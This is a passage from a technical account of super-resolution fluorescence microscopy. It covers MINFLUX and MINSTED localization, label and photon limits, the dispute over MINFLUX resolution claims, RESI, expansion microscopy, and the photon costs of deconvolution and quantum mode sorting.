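The red laser's intensity was 30 watts per square centimetre, while STED typically needs megawatts. PALM and STORM avoid intense light by taking much longer and collecting many photons from each molecule, one molecule at a time. When FPALM collected only about 100 photons per molecule, the features it imaged on a sapphire crystal were about 86 nanometres wide. Hess and colleagues calculated that a precision of 20 nanometres across a field 10 micrometres wide would take more than nine hours, even if nothing moved.

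### Searching with darkness

Balzarotti and colleagues start their account of MINFLUX with a thought experiment in which a demon keeps the dark centre of a doughnut-shaped beam exactly on a molecule. The beam is like the ring in a STED microscope, but in a colour that makes molecules glow. The molecule would never emit a photon, yet the demon would always know where it was. Real experimenters don't know where to aim, so the molecule emits a few photons, which they use to work out how far off their aim was.

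The principle is easiest to see in one dimension. Near a dark line, the intensity of the light rises as the square of the distance from the line. Place the dark line first at −*L*/2 and then at +*L*/2, with the molecule at an unknown position *x* in between. The expected photon counts are proportional to

*n*₀ ∝ (*x* + *L*/2)² and *n*₁ ∝ (*x* − *L*/2)².

The molecule's brightness and the laser's power affect both counts equally and cancel in the ratio. Solving for the position gives

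*x* = *L* × [1/(1 + √(*n*₁/*n*₀)) − 1/2].

Suppose that *L* is 50 nanometres and the detector counts 64 photons with the dark line on the left and 36 with it on the right. The square root is then 6/8, and *x* is 3.6 nanometres to the right of the middle.

The precision follows from the shot noise in these counts. For a molecule in the middle, each photon is equally likely to come from either exposure, so the fraction that comes from the first is one half, with an uncertainty of 1/(2√*N*). If the molecule moves by a small distance, the expected fraction changes by 2/*L* times that distance. Dividing the uncertainty by this slope gives

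σ = *L*/(4√*N*).

With *L* at 50 nanometres, 100 photons give an uncertainty of 1.25 nanometres in the middle and 2.5 nanometres at either end. In effect, MINFLUX replaces the spread of the blurred spot, *s*, which is fixed by diffraction, with *L*/4, and the experimenter chooses *L*. The wavelength doesn't appear in the formula as long as *L* is small enough for the square law to hold.

A small *L* works only if the experimenter already knows roughly where the molecule is, so the search proceeds in stages. If *L* is ten times the current uncertainty, 100 photons reduce that uncertainty to a quarter. The pattern can then shrink by the same factor, and another 100 photons reduce the uncertainty to a quarter again. A camera would need 16 times as many photons for each of these steps. Commercial instruments go through the stages automatically. The one in *Concurrent diffusion of nicotinic acetylcholine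 receptors and fluorescent cholesterol* repeated its first scan until it detected a molecule, then did four more rounds with progressively smaller patterns.

Background light limits how far shrinking the pattern can improve the precision. If there are β background photons for every photon from the molecule, the same calculation gives σ = *L*(1 + β)/(4√*N*), where *N* counts all the photons. A molecule closer to the dark centre receives less light, so at a fixed laser power β grows as 1/*L*². Once the background equals the signal, shrinking the pattern further worsens the precision. A stronger laser doesn't help if the background comes from the laser itself, for example because the dark centre isn't completely dark. In the first MINFLUX microscope, the intensity there was less than 0.2 percent of the peak.

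### The first MINFLUX results

Hell's group in Göttingen, with collaborators in Sweden and Argentina, released the first MINFLUX results in late 2016, and *Science* published them in 2017. To locate a molecule in two dimensions, they centred the doughnut on each corner of a triangle and once on its middle, then compared the four photon counts. The corners lay on a circle of diameter *L*. With *L* at 50 nanometres, locating a single dye molecule to a precision of 5 nanometres took about 27 photons. They calculated that an ideal camera would need about 600, or 22 times as many.

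To test resolution, the team attached fluorophores to small tiles of folded DNA at known spacings. The fluorophores switched on and off at random, as in STORM, and the team kept only data from the periods when exactly one was glowing. At a spacing of 6 nanometres, with *L* at 50 nanometres and 1,000 photons per localization, the average precision was 1.2 nanometres, and the fluorophores appeared as clearly separated clusters. The team calculated that a camera would achieve 3.8 nanometres with the same number of photons. This assumed a camera with no electronic noise, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the older method.

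The doughnut improved only the precision, though. The 6-nanometre resolution still depended on switching, because two fluorophores glowing at the same time would have given four counts that matched neither position.

In the same work, the team tracked parts of ribosomes, which make proteins, inside living *E. coli* bacteria. The microscope measured a position every 125 microseconds, using nine photons on average. The precision was only about 48 nanometres, because the protein label kept blinking and the beam couldn't follow it closely. But a typical track contained 742 positions, compared with the 15 or fewer a camera usually gets from such a label, so the estimates of how fast the particles moved were much more reliable. The experiment didn't try to separate two molecules, so it didn't test resolution in the usual sense.

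### MINSTED

MINSTED, also from Hell's group, locates a molecule with a STED beam, whose ring switches molecules off. An ordinary beam excites the molecule, which is more likely to glow the closer it is to the centre of the ring. The microscope therefore searches for the point where the signal is highest, as *MINSTED fluorescence localization and nanoscopy* explains. The signal barely changes near the top of the peak, which makes position hard to measure there, so MINSTED moves the beams in a small circle around the molecule to keep it on the peak's steep side. Each time the detector registers a photon, the circle's centre moves a little towards where the beams were pointing, and the ring becomes stronger, which narrows the peak. The ring also suppresses stray fluorescence nearby, so background affects MINSTED less than MINFLUX.

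Weber, von der Emde and colleagues (2022), in *MINSTED nanoscopy enters the Ångström localization range*, narrowed the peak to 24 nanometres within about 80 photons. They reached a precision of 1 nanometre after 400 photons, while an ideal camera would need about 11,000 for the same precision. They reached 0.47 nanometres after 2,000 photons and estimated 0.23 nanometres for 10,000, which is about an eighth of the width of the dye molecule.

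The 2.3-ångström figure is an extrapolation and describes a single localization, which took about a fifth of a second. The team split long recordings into shorter blocks, measured how much the positions varied from block to block, and extrapolated to the full number of photons. Only 39 recordings were long enough for this. When new dye molecules bound to the same site over 40 minutes, their positions agreed only to slightly under 1 nanometre, mostly because the sites drifted by about 0.7 nanometres. The figure of slightly under 1 nanometre is the relevant one for a map of a structure, because an image takes many minutes to record.

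| Experiment | Photons per localization | Precision | Separation resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM, 2006 | about 3,000 | 8 nm | about 40 nm shown, 20 nm estimated |
| MINFLUX, 2016 | 1,000 | 1.2 nm | 6 nm |
| MINSTED, 2022 | 2,000 | 0.47 nm | 4 nm |

Between 2006 and 2022 the precision improved 17-fold, and the demonstrated separation shrank about tenfold. Molecules 4 nanometres apart are only about two dye-widths from each other, and dyes this close can start to affect each other's light.

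### Walking proteins and distances inside molecules

Kinesin is a motor protein that carries cargo along the cell's internal tracks in steps of 8 nanometres. To see single steps at full speed, biophysicists used to attach a bead far larger than the protein and follow the bead. In 2023 Hell's group tracked kinesin with a dye about a nanometre across, in *MINFLUX dissects the unimpeded walking of kinesin-1*. They located the dye with a precision of about 1.7 nanometres in a millisecond from some 20 photons, which by the formula corresponds to a pattern about 30 nanometres wide. This was fast enough to follow the protein at the concentrations of its fuel, ATP, found in cells. The group found that kinesin takes up ATP while only one of its two "feet" is on the track, and that its stalk rotates as it walks.

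Sahl and colleagues (2024) used MINFLUX to measure distances within single proteins. They attached two fluorophores to the same molecule, located each while the other was dark, and subtracted the positions. Tests on proteins and shorter amino-acid chains with known dimensions gave correct distances from 1 to 10 nanometres, with a precision of ångströms. The usual optical method infers such distances from how much energy passes from one dye to another, and it works only over a limited range. Sahl and colleagues saw each fluorophore separately, so unlike Booth and colleagues, they didn't have to assume that there were exactly two.

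In 2025 Hell's group measured the distance between two molecules that glowed the whole time, as little as 8 nanometres apart, using light with a wavelength of 640 nanometres. A dark line can't cover both molecules at once, so the signal never falls to zero. If the molecules are at −*a* and +*a*, the signal with the line at *x* is proportional to (*x* − *a*)² + (*x* + *a*)², or 2*x*² + 2*a*², and its minimum gives *a*. This method gets around the diffraction limit without switching, but only for a very simple object. The observer has to know how many molecules there are, and any background light makes them seem further apart than they are.

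Other researchers have recently tried to get more information from each photon. Balzarotti and colleagues stressed that their method needed no prior assumptions about where the molecule was. *Bayesian MINFLUX localization microscopy* (2025) instead uses Bayesian statistics, with a computer estimating the probability that the molecule is at each position and updating it as photons arrive. This should help most in fast tracking, where few photons are available.

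Scheiderer, Marin and Ries (2024) conclude in *MINFLUX achieves molecular resolution with minimal photons* that MINFLUX greatly outperforms cameras at tracking single molecules. For imaging, its advantage depends on the specimen. MINFLUX locates one molecule at a time and is slow, so it works best on small areas with sparse labels, such as a single synapse. Other super-resolution methods still give more detailed images of densely packed structures, such as the internal skeleton of a nerve cell, according to the review *Super-resolution imaging of the neuronal cytoskeleton*.

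## What limits super-resolution fluorescence microscopy now

A microscope can now locate a single fluorophore to within a nanometre, but in cells super-resolution methods reach 15 to 20 nanometres, according to Reinhardt, Masullo and colleagues (2023), in *Ångström-resolution fluorescence microscopy*. Diffraction has little to do with the difference. The microscope records the positions of fluorophores, which labels attach to the proteins that biologists want to map. Most of today's limits come from these labels or from the time it takes to collect the light.

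### How many labels an image needs

To show a pattern that repeats every 20 nanometres, an image needs a label at least every 10 nanometres. Labels 20 nanometres apart would all sample the same point of the repeat, so the pattern would look uniform. A 10-nanometre spacing requires 10,000 labels per square micrometre (100 rows of 100). By the same rule, *Benchmarking Thiolate-Driven Photoswitching of Cyanine Dyes* gives a resolution of 40 nanometres for 2,500 labels per square micrometre. In a solid structure, a resolution of 20 nanometres requires a million labels per cubic micrometre.

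Real labels land at random, so they leave gaps. At an average density of 10,000 labels per square micrometre, 37 percent of squares 10 nanometres wide contain none. Tripling the density reduces this to 5 percent. Data from microtubules, the hollow tubes in a cell's skeleton, are roughly consistent with this. In *Parameter-free rendering of single-molecule localization microscopy data for parameter-free resolution estimation*, the resolution kept improving up to 30,000 to 40,000 localizations per square micrometre, although some labels were probably counted more than once. The simulations in *Quality of biological images, reconstructed using localization microscopy data* suggest that for complex structures, label density matters more than localization precision, even at unrealistically high densities.

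Dense labelling also makes switching harder. If the software can handle only one glowing molecule per square micrometre at a time, then at 10,000 labels per square micrometre each dye has to stay dark about 10,000 times as long as it glows. Software that can separate five overlapping spots reduces that ratio to about 2,000.

How well a microscope can resolve a protein complex with a fixed number of parts depends on the fraction of parts it detects. Clowsley, Meletiou and colleagues (2025), in *MINFLUX microscopy resolves subunits of the cardiac ryanodine receptor*, studied a calcium channel made of four identical subunits and detected about half of their labelling sites. At that rate, at least one subunit shows up in about 94 percent of channels, which is enough to count the channels. Working out which way a channel faces takes at least three subunits, which show up in only a third of channels,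 and all four show up in about 7 percent.

### The distance between dye and protein

Biologists usually attach dyes with antibodies, which are 7 to 12 nanometres long. They often use two, one that binds the protein and a second that binds the first and carries the dyes. The dye can then sit well over 10 nanometres from its target, and collecting more photons locates the dye more precisely without reducing that distance. Patterson, Davidson and colleagues warned in *Superresolution Imaging using Single-Molecule Localization* (2010) that the distance from dye to target and the number of dyes on each antibody were often uncertain.

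A smaller label reduces the error. Clowsley and colleagues engineered cells to produce the channel with a green fluorescent protein built in, then attached the dye with a nanobody, a single-piece antibody fragment. This reduced the error to 3 or 4 nanometres. Because the cells must be engineered first, the method doesn't suit tissue taken from a patient.

A label that adds even a few nanometres can distort a measurement. The nuclear pore, a channel through the membrane around a cell's nucleus, contains 32 copies of a protein called Nup96, arranged in pairs. In electron microscopy, the two members of a pair are about 10 nanometres apart sideways and 3 in depth. Using nanobody labels, Reinhardt and colleagues measured 11.9 and 5.4 nanometres, which they consider consistent with the electron microscopy distances given the label's size.

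### Dyes that tilt and dyes that interact

Dyes that can't rotate freely can cause position errors of tens of nanometres. A fluorophore emits most of its light at right angles to its axis, so if it is stuck at a tilt, more light enters one side of the lens than the other. This imbalance matters most when the molecule is slightly out of focus. A flexible link lets the dye tumble, which averages out the error, but it also lets the dye move further from the protein it labels.

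When two dyes are less than about 10 nanometres apart, an excited one can pass its energy directly to the other without emitting a photon. The transfer rate is inversely proportional to the sixth power of the distance between them. In STORM, this transfer can switch a dark dye back on early, so that both glow at once and the computer finds one false position between them. Better precision doesn't prevent this, and according to Reinhardt and colleagues, energy transfer ultimately limits even MINFLUX and MINSTED when the dyes are permanently attached.

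### Replacing the dye instead of preserving it

A permanently attached dye can emit only a limited number of photons before it bleaches. In an experiment with DNA strands, Booth and colleagues could expose each image for only half a second before bleaching became a problem.

DNA-PAINT, a version of PAINT, avoids this by constantly replacing the dyes. The biologist attaches a short "docking" strand of DNA to the protein and adds matching dye-carrying strands to the surrounding liquid. A dye strand binds for a fraction of a second and leaves, and later another binds with a fresh photon budget. Neighbouring sites are rarely occupied at once, so the dyes seldom exchange energy either.

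Light then destroys the docking strands instead, by producing reactive forms of oxygen that alter the DNA until dye strands no longer bind properly. In *Optimizing Effective Labeling Efficiency in MINFLUX 3D DNA-PAINT Microscopy*, Soeller, Bokhobza and colleagues (2025) found that each site received only about one to three visits from dye strands over several hours of MINFLUX imaging. When they repeated the docking sequence several times on each strand, the number of visits more than tripled. The free dyes also add background light, so biologists have to keep their concentration low and wait longer for each visit.

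### Does MINFLUX resolve what its precision suggests?

In 2020 Hell's group published MINFLUX images of nuclear pores in cells and claimed a resolution of 1 to 3 nanometres. In *At the molecular resolution with MINFLUX?*, Prakash (2022) objected that this figure was the localization precision of the dyes, and that the tag holding each dye was 3 to 3.5 nanometres across. The group had also discarded localizations with few photons, which improves the average precision but removes parts of the structure from the image. Prakash argued that MINFLUX had not yet resolved anything finer than 40 nanometres in a biological sample.

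Prakash and Curd (2023) reanalyzed the group's data in *Assessment of 3D MINFLUX data for quantitative structural biology in cells* and confirmed the precision of 1 to 3 nanometres. But a cloud of localizations with a standard deviation of 3 nanometres is about 7 nanometres wide at half its height, so they would not expect MINFLUX to separate molecules closer than that. The images contained 450 to 1,200 localizations per square micrometre, compared with 2,600 to 3,450 in STORM images of the same kind of cell with the same label. Individual pores rarely showed their eightfold symmetry. In one data set, the two rings of Nup96 in each pore appeared 40.5 nanometres apart instead of about 50. The claim about living cells depended on two pores and 38 localizations.

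Gwosch, Balzarotti and colleagues (2023) answered in the same issue of *Nature Methods*. They argued that a fluorescence microscope can only resolve fluorophores, and that precision amounts to resolution as long as the microscope identifies each fluorophore separately. Pores in a cell also vary in shape, so a spread of diameters might be real. They attributed the 40.5 nanometres to tilted pores and got about 47 after correcting for the tilt. Prakash and Curd had considered this explanation and rejected it, because it would take a tilt of about 36 degrees, which would also have smeared out the sharp peak in the data. Gwosch and colleagues did accept that fewer labels had shown up than in the STORM images, and mainly blamed the dye. (Hell co-founded Abberior Instruments, which sells MINFLUX microscopes, and two of the reply's authors worked there.)

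The reply is right about fluorophores that the microscope can tell apart, but telling them apart is hard because a single dye that goes dark and lights up again gives two localizations a few nanometres apart, just as two neighbouring dyes do. The critics were right that the 2020 images didn't show the structure of the pores at 1 to 3 nanometres.

Later work supports the reply's view that the missing labels were not an inherent fault of MINFLUX. With DNA-PAINT, Soeller and colleagues detected 55 to 68 percent of the Nup96 sites, about as many as good camera-based methods detect. Clowsley and colleagues found groups of three or four spots that fit the channel's subunits, whose labels should be about 16 nanometres apart, well below Prakash's 40 nanometres. Where the channels were crowded, though, they often couldn't tell which spots belonged to the same channel.

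### RESI

RESI (resolution enhancement by sequential imaging), which Reinhardt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses DNA to identify which molecule a localization came from. They attach one of four docking sequences at random to each copy of the protein. Then they add dye strands that match the first sequence, record an image, wash the strands away and repeat with the next sequence. When two neighbours have different sequences, they never appear in the same round, so each small cloud of localizations comes from one molecule. Averaging *K* localizations from a cloud improves the precision from σ to σ/√*K*.

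This applies the principle of PALM a second time, with localizations in place of photons. For nuclear pores in cells, an average of 38 localizations per molecule improved the precision about sixfold, to 1 nanometre, and separated the two members of most Nup96 pairs. On folded DNA, 254 localizations per site gave a precision of 0.13 nanometres. The group resolved two docking strands attached to adjacent bases of that DNA and measured them as 0.85 nanometres apart, where the expected distance was about 0.7.

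RESI uses an ordinary fluorescence microscope, but it needs several rounds of imaging, and the images must line up to within the final precision. Imaging the nuclear pores took 100 minutes, and imaging a membrane protein called CD20 took 4.4 hours, so the cells have to be fixed (chemically preserved). With four sequences assigned at random, a quarter of neighbouring pairs get the same one, and RESI can't separate those pairs. Using more sequences would reduce this fraction but require more rounds.

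RESI doesn't make the label smaller. Reinhardt and colleagues used it to image CD20, the target of rituximab, an antibody used against blood cancers. They found that nearly half of the CD20 in untreated cells was in pairs and that rituximab gathered it into chains. But the 13.5 nanometres they measured between the two molecules in a pair partly reflects the size of the labels. Sugars on the cell surface allow a smaller label. Cells will build in a modified sugar with a chemical handle only three atoms long, and the DNA strand attaches to that handle. RESI has imaged such sugars at a resolution of 0.9 nanometres, according to *Low-affinity exchangeable probes for super-resolution and long-term fluorescence imaging*.

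### Time, motion and damage to living cells

Movement in living cells limits resolution because finer images take much longer to record. To halve the smallest visible detail in a flat structure, localization microscopy needs four times as many labels and four times as many photons from each. If the dyes are no brighter and no more of them glow at once, the image takes 16 times as long. To keep the finer detail from blurring, the specimen can move only half as far during that time, so it has to move 32 times more slowly.

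For a thin strand, the number of labels only doubles, so the image takes eight times as long. Fox-Roberts, Marsh and colleagues found in *Local dimensionality determines imaging speed in localization microscopy* (2017) that the maximum speed varies by orders of magnitude, depending on whether the structure is more like a point, a strand or a sheet. If an operator activates too many molecules at once to save time, the software produces false structures without warning.

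*Complementarity of PALM and SOFI for super-resolution live-cell imaging of focal adhesions* (Deschout, Lukes and colleagues, 2016) describes how combining PALM with SOFI, which analyzes how overlapping spots flicker, brought the time per image below 10 seconds. Focal adhesions, the patches where a cell grips a surface, move slowly enough for this, but cargo carried by a motor protein can travel several micrometres in that time. *Ultrafast single-molecule imaging reveals focal adhesion nano-architecture and molecular dynamics* (Fujiwara, Tsunoyama and colleagues, 2023) reports using a much faster camera to cut recording times about 30-fold. The precision was 19 to 29 nanometres, which makes the cloud of estimated positions for each molecule about 45 to 70 nanometres wide.

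Because MINFLUX locates one molecule at a time, Soeller and colleagues needed about 3 hours to reach their best labelling efficiency in an area of 2 square micrometres, and up to 12 hours in an area of 25 square micrometres. RESI, which uses a camera, imaged about 4,500 square micrometres in 100 minutes.

Stronger light can speed up imaging but damages cells. Prakash put the peak intensity in the live MINFLUX experiment at 10 to 50 kilowatts per square centimetre, compared with about 0.1 for camera-based localization. Peak intensity is only a rough guide to damage, because a scanned beam lights each point briefly. Living cells tolerate less light than fixed ones, and some of the chemicals that make dyes blink are also toxic.

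One compromise is to film a live cell, then fix it and image it at higher resolution. *Automating multimodal microscopy with NanoJ-Fluidics* describes computer-controlled pumps that fix and label the cell on the microscope. The live film had a resolution of 172 nanometres at best, and the finer image showed only the moment when the cell was fixed.

### Swelling the specimen

Expansion microscopy enlarges the specimen instead of reducing the blur. Edward Boyden's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced it in 2015. Researchers soak a fixed cell in the ingredients of a gel similar to the absorbent in nappies, anchor the labels or proteins to the gel as it sets, and break down whatever would hold the cell together. They then add water, which makes the gel swell evenly and moves the labels apart. The first version expanded specimens about 4.5 times in each direction, so an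 ordinary microscope could show details of about 70 nanometres. Repeating the process expanded them about 20 times and improved the resolution to about 25 nanometres.

All five conditions behind Abbe's limit still hold when the specimen is expanded. The microscope's resolution is unchanged, but two proteins that were 70 nanometres apart are now more than 300 nanometres apart. Abbe's theory doesn't require a specimen to stay the same size, but for more than a century hardly anyone thought of changing its size.

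Expansion also reduces the error caused by the size of the label. A 10-nanometre antibody added after a 4.5-fold expansion causes an error of only about 2 nanometres on the original scale, and it can reach proteins that were too crowded before. But expansion spreads the same number of labels through a larger volume, about 90 times larger at 4.5-fold and 8,000 times larger at 20-fold, so the image becomes much dimmer. The gel can also stretch unevenly, and an error of 3 percent would change a measured distance of one micrometre by 30 nanometres. The method can't show movement, because the cell is dead and partly dissolved.

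### Records and everyday results

The finest results come from folded DNA, where the spacing is known in advance, the background is low and every site is easy to reach. The review *MINFLUX nanoscopy* notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated MINFLUX advances on such samples or on nuclear pores.

| Method and specimen | Localization precision | Separation resolved |
|---|---|---|
| RESI on folded DNA | 0.13 nm | 0.85 nm |
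| RESI on nuclear pores in cells | 1 nm | about 12 nm |
| MINFLUX on calcium channels in cells | about 3 nm | about 16 nm |
| STORM on cell-surface sugars | about 10 nm | about 25 nm |

The STORM figures come from *Ångström-resolution imaging of cell-surface glycans*, in which an ordinary microscope resolved about 250 nanometres on the same sample. They are close to what a biologist can expect from fixed cells without special effort. DNA-PAINT resolves finer detail, about 10 nanometres, and no longer needs a specialist's instrument. *Super-resolution imaging in whole cells and tissues via DNA-PAINT* used a commercial confocal microscope to locate labels on nuclear pores, microtubules and mitochondria to within 3.3 to 4 nanometres. Structured illumination, which resolves about 100 nanometres, is still a common choice for living cells.

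Many users don't need the label to sit exactly on the protein. In *Hydrophobic interactions of FG-nucleoporins are required for dilating nuclear membrane pores*, biologists used MINFLUX to study how nuclear pores form after a cell divides. Their antibody and nanobody together put the dye several nanometres from its target. They accepted this because they had prepared every sample the same way and expected the same offset in each.

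## How much detail computation can recover from a blurred image

The last of the five conditions behind Abbe's limit is that the observer knows nothing about the object beforehand. An observer with some prior knowledge can use a computer to recover detail finer than the limit from a blurred image, without switchable labels or patterned light. The amount of detail recovered depends on the number of photons and on what the observer knows.

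### Recovering frequencies that the lens blocked

Endless stripes finer than Abbe's limit leave no trace in the image, but real objects have edges. A finite patch of stripes contains many spatial frequencies besides the stripes' own, because other waves have to cancel the stripes outside the patch. Some of these frequencies are low enough for the lens to pass, so the image contains a trace of the fine pattern.

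In theory this trace is enough to recover the object exactly. An object's Fourier transform is a curve showing the strength of every spatial frequency in it. If the object lies entirely within a known region, this curve is analytic, by a theorem that *Adaptive multipliers for extrapolation in frequency* (2025) applies to this problem. An analytic curve is so smooth that any stretch of it, however short, determines the rest. The lens passes the stretch below its cut-off, and if the image had no noise, a computer could extend that stretch to any frequency, a procedure called analytic continuation.

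The procedure fails with even a little noise. *Estimates for the SVD of the truncated Fourier transform* (2019) classes it as "severely ill-posed", because the answer doesn't depend continuously on the data. Two very different objects can produce images that differ by less than the noise, however weak the noise is.

We can describe the shape of a small object by a series of numbers called moments. The first gives its centre, the second its width and the third its lopsidedness, and each later moment adds finer detail. *Resolving starlight* (Tsang, 2019) reports that the number of photons needed to measure moment number μ from an ordinary image grows as 1/Δ^(2μ), where Δ is the width of the object relative to the blurred spot. For an object a tenth as wide as the spot, each moment takes about 100 times as many photons as the one before, so a moment ten places later takes about 10²⁰ times as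 many.

### Superoscillation

During the Second World War, antenna engineers worked out that an antenna of fixed size could in theory send out a beam as narrow as they liked. *Superoscillations* (2019) explains that such antennas proved impractical because they need extremely large currents, which waste most of the power as heat, and because small manufacturing errors ruin the beam.

In 1952 the Italian physicist Giuliano Toraldo di Francia applied the same mathematics to lenses. *Superoscillations* (2021) notes that people often credit this as the first attempt to beat the diffraction limit, though Synge's proposal was 24 years older. Toraldo di Francia's method divides the lens opening into rings that delay or dim the light by the right amounts. This produces a very narrow spot, of the kind whose energy requirements Miller and Monticone calculated, with a dark zone between it and its bright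 side lobes.

The narrow spot is an example of superoscillation, in which a sum of waves oscillates over a short stretch faster than any of the waves in it. *Superoscillations and Physical Applications* (2025) gives a simple case:

*f*(*x*) = [cos(*x*/*m*) + *ia* sin(*x*/*m*)]^*m*.

Multiplying this out gives a sum of waves, the finest of which is e^(*ix*). Near *x* = 0, however, the function is almost the same as e^(*iax*), which oscillates *a* times as fast. With *a* = 2 and *m* = 20, the function near *x* = 0 oscillates twice as fast as its finest component, but its amplitude elsewhere reaches 2²⁰, or about a million, times its amplitude there.

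In a microscope, a superoscillating spot is useful only if the object fits inside the dark zone. Otherwise the side lobes light up the surroundings and swamp the signal from the centre. The observer therefore needs to know that nothing lies outside a small region, as with analytic continuation.

### What deconvolution costs in photons

Deconvolution is the standard way to sharpen an image by computer. A lens weakens each spatial frequency by a known factor, and the program in effect divides by that factor. Just below the cut-off the factor is close to zero, so the division amplifies noise enormously. Programs limit this with prior knowledge, such as the fact that brightness can't be negative. This helps a lot with stars on a black sky, because it keeps noise from making the sky's estimated brightness negative, but it helps much less with smooth objects.

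In the early 1990s the astronomer Leon Lucy, after whom a widely used deconvolution method is named, calculated how much any such method could gain from *N* photons. *FIRST Extra-Galactic Surveys* outlines two arguments, the first of which uses the width of the blurred spot. If a single point gives a spot with standard deviation *s*, two equal points a distance *d* apart give a spot with variance *s*² + *d*²/4. Shot noise makes the measured variance uncertain by about *s*²√(2/*N*). Halving *d* cuts the extra variance to a quarter, so the uncertainty must fall by the same factor, which takes 16 times as many photons.

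But a slightly wide spot could also come from a short bar. A pair and a bar of the same overall width first differ in the fourth moment, and that difference is proportional to *d*⁴. Halving *d* makes the difference 16 times smaller, so telling them apart takes 256 times as many photons. *Asymptotics of Bayesian Error Probability and 2D Pair Superresolution* (2014) calls this eighth-power growth "prohibitive". The table shows the calculation for both cases, using a spot with *s* of 90 nanometres and a required difference of three times the shot noise.

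| Task | Photons for a pair 40 nm apart | Photons for a pair 20 nm apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the pair from a single point | 7,400 | 118,000 |
| Tell the pair from an evenly bright bar | about 60 million | about 15 billion |

The DNA stain that Gustafsson measured emits about 50,000 photons per molecule. Two of these molecules 40 nanometres apart could emit enough light for the first task, but about 600 times too little for the second.

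In 1955 Toraldo di Francia wrote, "Mathematics cannot set any lower limit for the distance of two resolvable points." Chen and Moitra (2020), in *Algorithmic Foundations for the Diffraction Limit*, proved him right and extended the result to any fixed number of points. As the points get closer, the number of photons needed grows only as a power of the inverse of their separation, though that power rises steeply with the number of points.

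When an image contains many points, the number of photons needed to resolve them depends sharply on their spacing. If neighbouring points are closer than about 1.15 times Abbe's limit, the number needed for some arrangements grows exponentially with the square root of the number of points. Above 1.53 times Abbe's limit, the growth is always moderate. For green light and a numerical aperture of 1.4, these separations are 206 and 273 nanometres. Computation can therefore fail in a crowded scene even when the points are farther apart than Abbe's limit.

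### Sorting light before counting it

Lucy assumed that a camera records where each photon lands. *Super-resolution microscopy via fluctuation-enhanced spatial mode demultiplexing* (Kurdziałek, 2025) lists this among the assumptions of ordinary imaging. For a long time, hardly anyone tried to drop it. Starting in the 1960s, the engineer Carl Helstrom worked out the best measurements that quantum mechanics allows, including one for deciding whether a blur comes from one source or two. But Helstrom thought no known apparatus could carry out that measurement, and the calculated improvements seemed modest.

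Tsang, Nair and Lu (2015), in *Quantum Theory of Superresolution for Two Incoherent Optical Point Sources*, asked a slightly different question: how precisely can anyone measure the separation of two equally bright points? For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spot and points much closer than its width, the Fisher information in an ordinary image is about

*N* *d*²/(8*s*⁴),

which falls to zero as the points meet. They named this effect Rayleigh's curse. They then calculated the information in the light itself, which is the most that any measurement could extract, and found that it is the same at every separation:

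*N*/(4*s*²).

The paper uses σ for the spread *s*, so its formula is *N*/(4σ²). With *s* at 90 nanometres and 10,000 photons, the second formula allows an error as small as 1.8 nanometres, however close the points are. An unbiased estimate of the separation from an ordinary image has an error of at least 11 nanometres for points 20 nanometres apart, and at least 23 nanometres, more than twice the separation, for points 10 nanometres apart.

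They also found a measurement, spatial-mode demultiplexing (SPADE), that extracts all of this information. A photon from a point at the exact centre of the image arrives as a wave with a single hump. Moving the point slightly to one side adds a small amount of a second shape, with a positive lobe on one side and a negative lobe on the other. SPADE sorts the light by shape, or mode, and counts the photons in each. When *d* is small, the chance of detecting a photon in the two-lobed mode is about *d*²/(16*s*²).

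For points 20 nanometres apart, this comes to about 31 photons out of 10,000, whereas a single point in the centre would give none. Shot noise makes the count uncertain by about 6, so the count gives the separation to within 1.8 nanometres. On a camera, the same 31 photons would land among nearly 10,000 others, whose shot noise is about 100.

The method works because the two points emit independently. Each photon comes from one side or the other, and in both cases its wave contains some of the two-lobed mode. If the points emitted in step, their contributions to that mode would cancel.

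A simple sorter splits the light into two copies, flips one and recombines them. Symmetric modes leave through one exit and antisymmetric modes through the other.

Sorting gets more information out of the frequencies the lens passes, but the lens still passes none above Abbe's cut-off. Tsang compares the quantum bound to the second law of thermodynamics because the bound holds for every optical design and all later computation. But the bound applies to a given lens and given emitter behaviour, so methods that switch molecules on and off can still get past it.

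### Why real scenes are harder

The information stays constant only if the observer already knows that there are exactly two points, that they are equally bright, and where their midpoint is, because the sorter must be centred there. A camera can find the midpoint first, which uses some of the photons, but simulations suggest that sorting still performs better. Any remaining misalignment has the same effect as making the object wider.

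Unequal brightness is a more serious problem. *Quantum-limited superresolution of two arbitrary incoherent point sources* (2024) finds that the advantage remains only if the two sources' photon numbers are close enough. Another objection is that Rayleigh's curse returns when the sources emit partly in step. Tsang, who has an obvious stake in the argument, replies that this happens only if the sources are strongly correlated, and that there is no good reason to expect such correlation in stars or fluorophores.

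For more complex objects, sorting reduces the number of photons needed to measure each moment, but the number still rises steeply from one moment to the next. If the object is a tenth as wide as the spot, ten further moments take about 10¹⁰ times as many photons with a sorter, compared with 10²⁰ for a camera. Quantum mechanics rules out any measurement with slower growth than the sorter's, so better detectors won't solve the problem. Objects much larger than the spot need so many moments that sorting may have no advantage. Kurdziałek suggests scanning such objects one spot at a time and using blinking labels, whose fluctuations contain extra information. In the calculations, blinking reduced the number of frames needed for the eighth moment nearly a thousandfold, but nobody had yet combined the two in an experiment.

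### Experiments with sorted light

Early experiments confirmed the principle but wasted much of the light. One had an efficiency of only 0.7 percent. Another came within a factor of two of the quantum bound, but only when the photons lost by its hologram were not counted.

Santamaria Amato, Triggiani and Lupo (2026), in *Experimental subdiffraction source discrimination enabled by spatial demultiplexing and single-photon detectors*, tested whether a sorter could detect a faint source next to a bright one, as in a search for planets around other stars. Two light-emitting diodes stood in for the star and the planet. Real sorters send some light to the wrong detector, an error called crosstalk, so the team reported a planet only if the two-lobed modes contained more photons than the star alone would normally put there. They calculated that a sorter beats an ideal camera if crosstalk is below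 about one photon in nine. Their sorter's crosstalk was about one in a hundred, and in tests with about 1,000 photons each, the sorter missed the planet less often than a simulated ideal camera did.

A perfect sorter's advantage over a camera keeps growing as the planet gets fainter or closer to the star. With crosstalk of one in a hundred, however, the team's formulas imply that the advantage levels off, with the sorter needing about one-twelfth as many photons as the camera.

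The plate that Booth and colleagues put behind their microscope's lens gives a similar benefit without a separate sorter. It brought the error for 50-nanometre DNA strands down to 39 nanometres. Their theory predicts that the plate helps only for separations below about 90 nanometres, but it also reduced the error for strands of 120 nanometres (from 53 to 28) and 180 nanometres (from 27 to 18), so some of the measured improvement probably had another cause.

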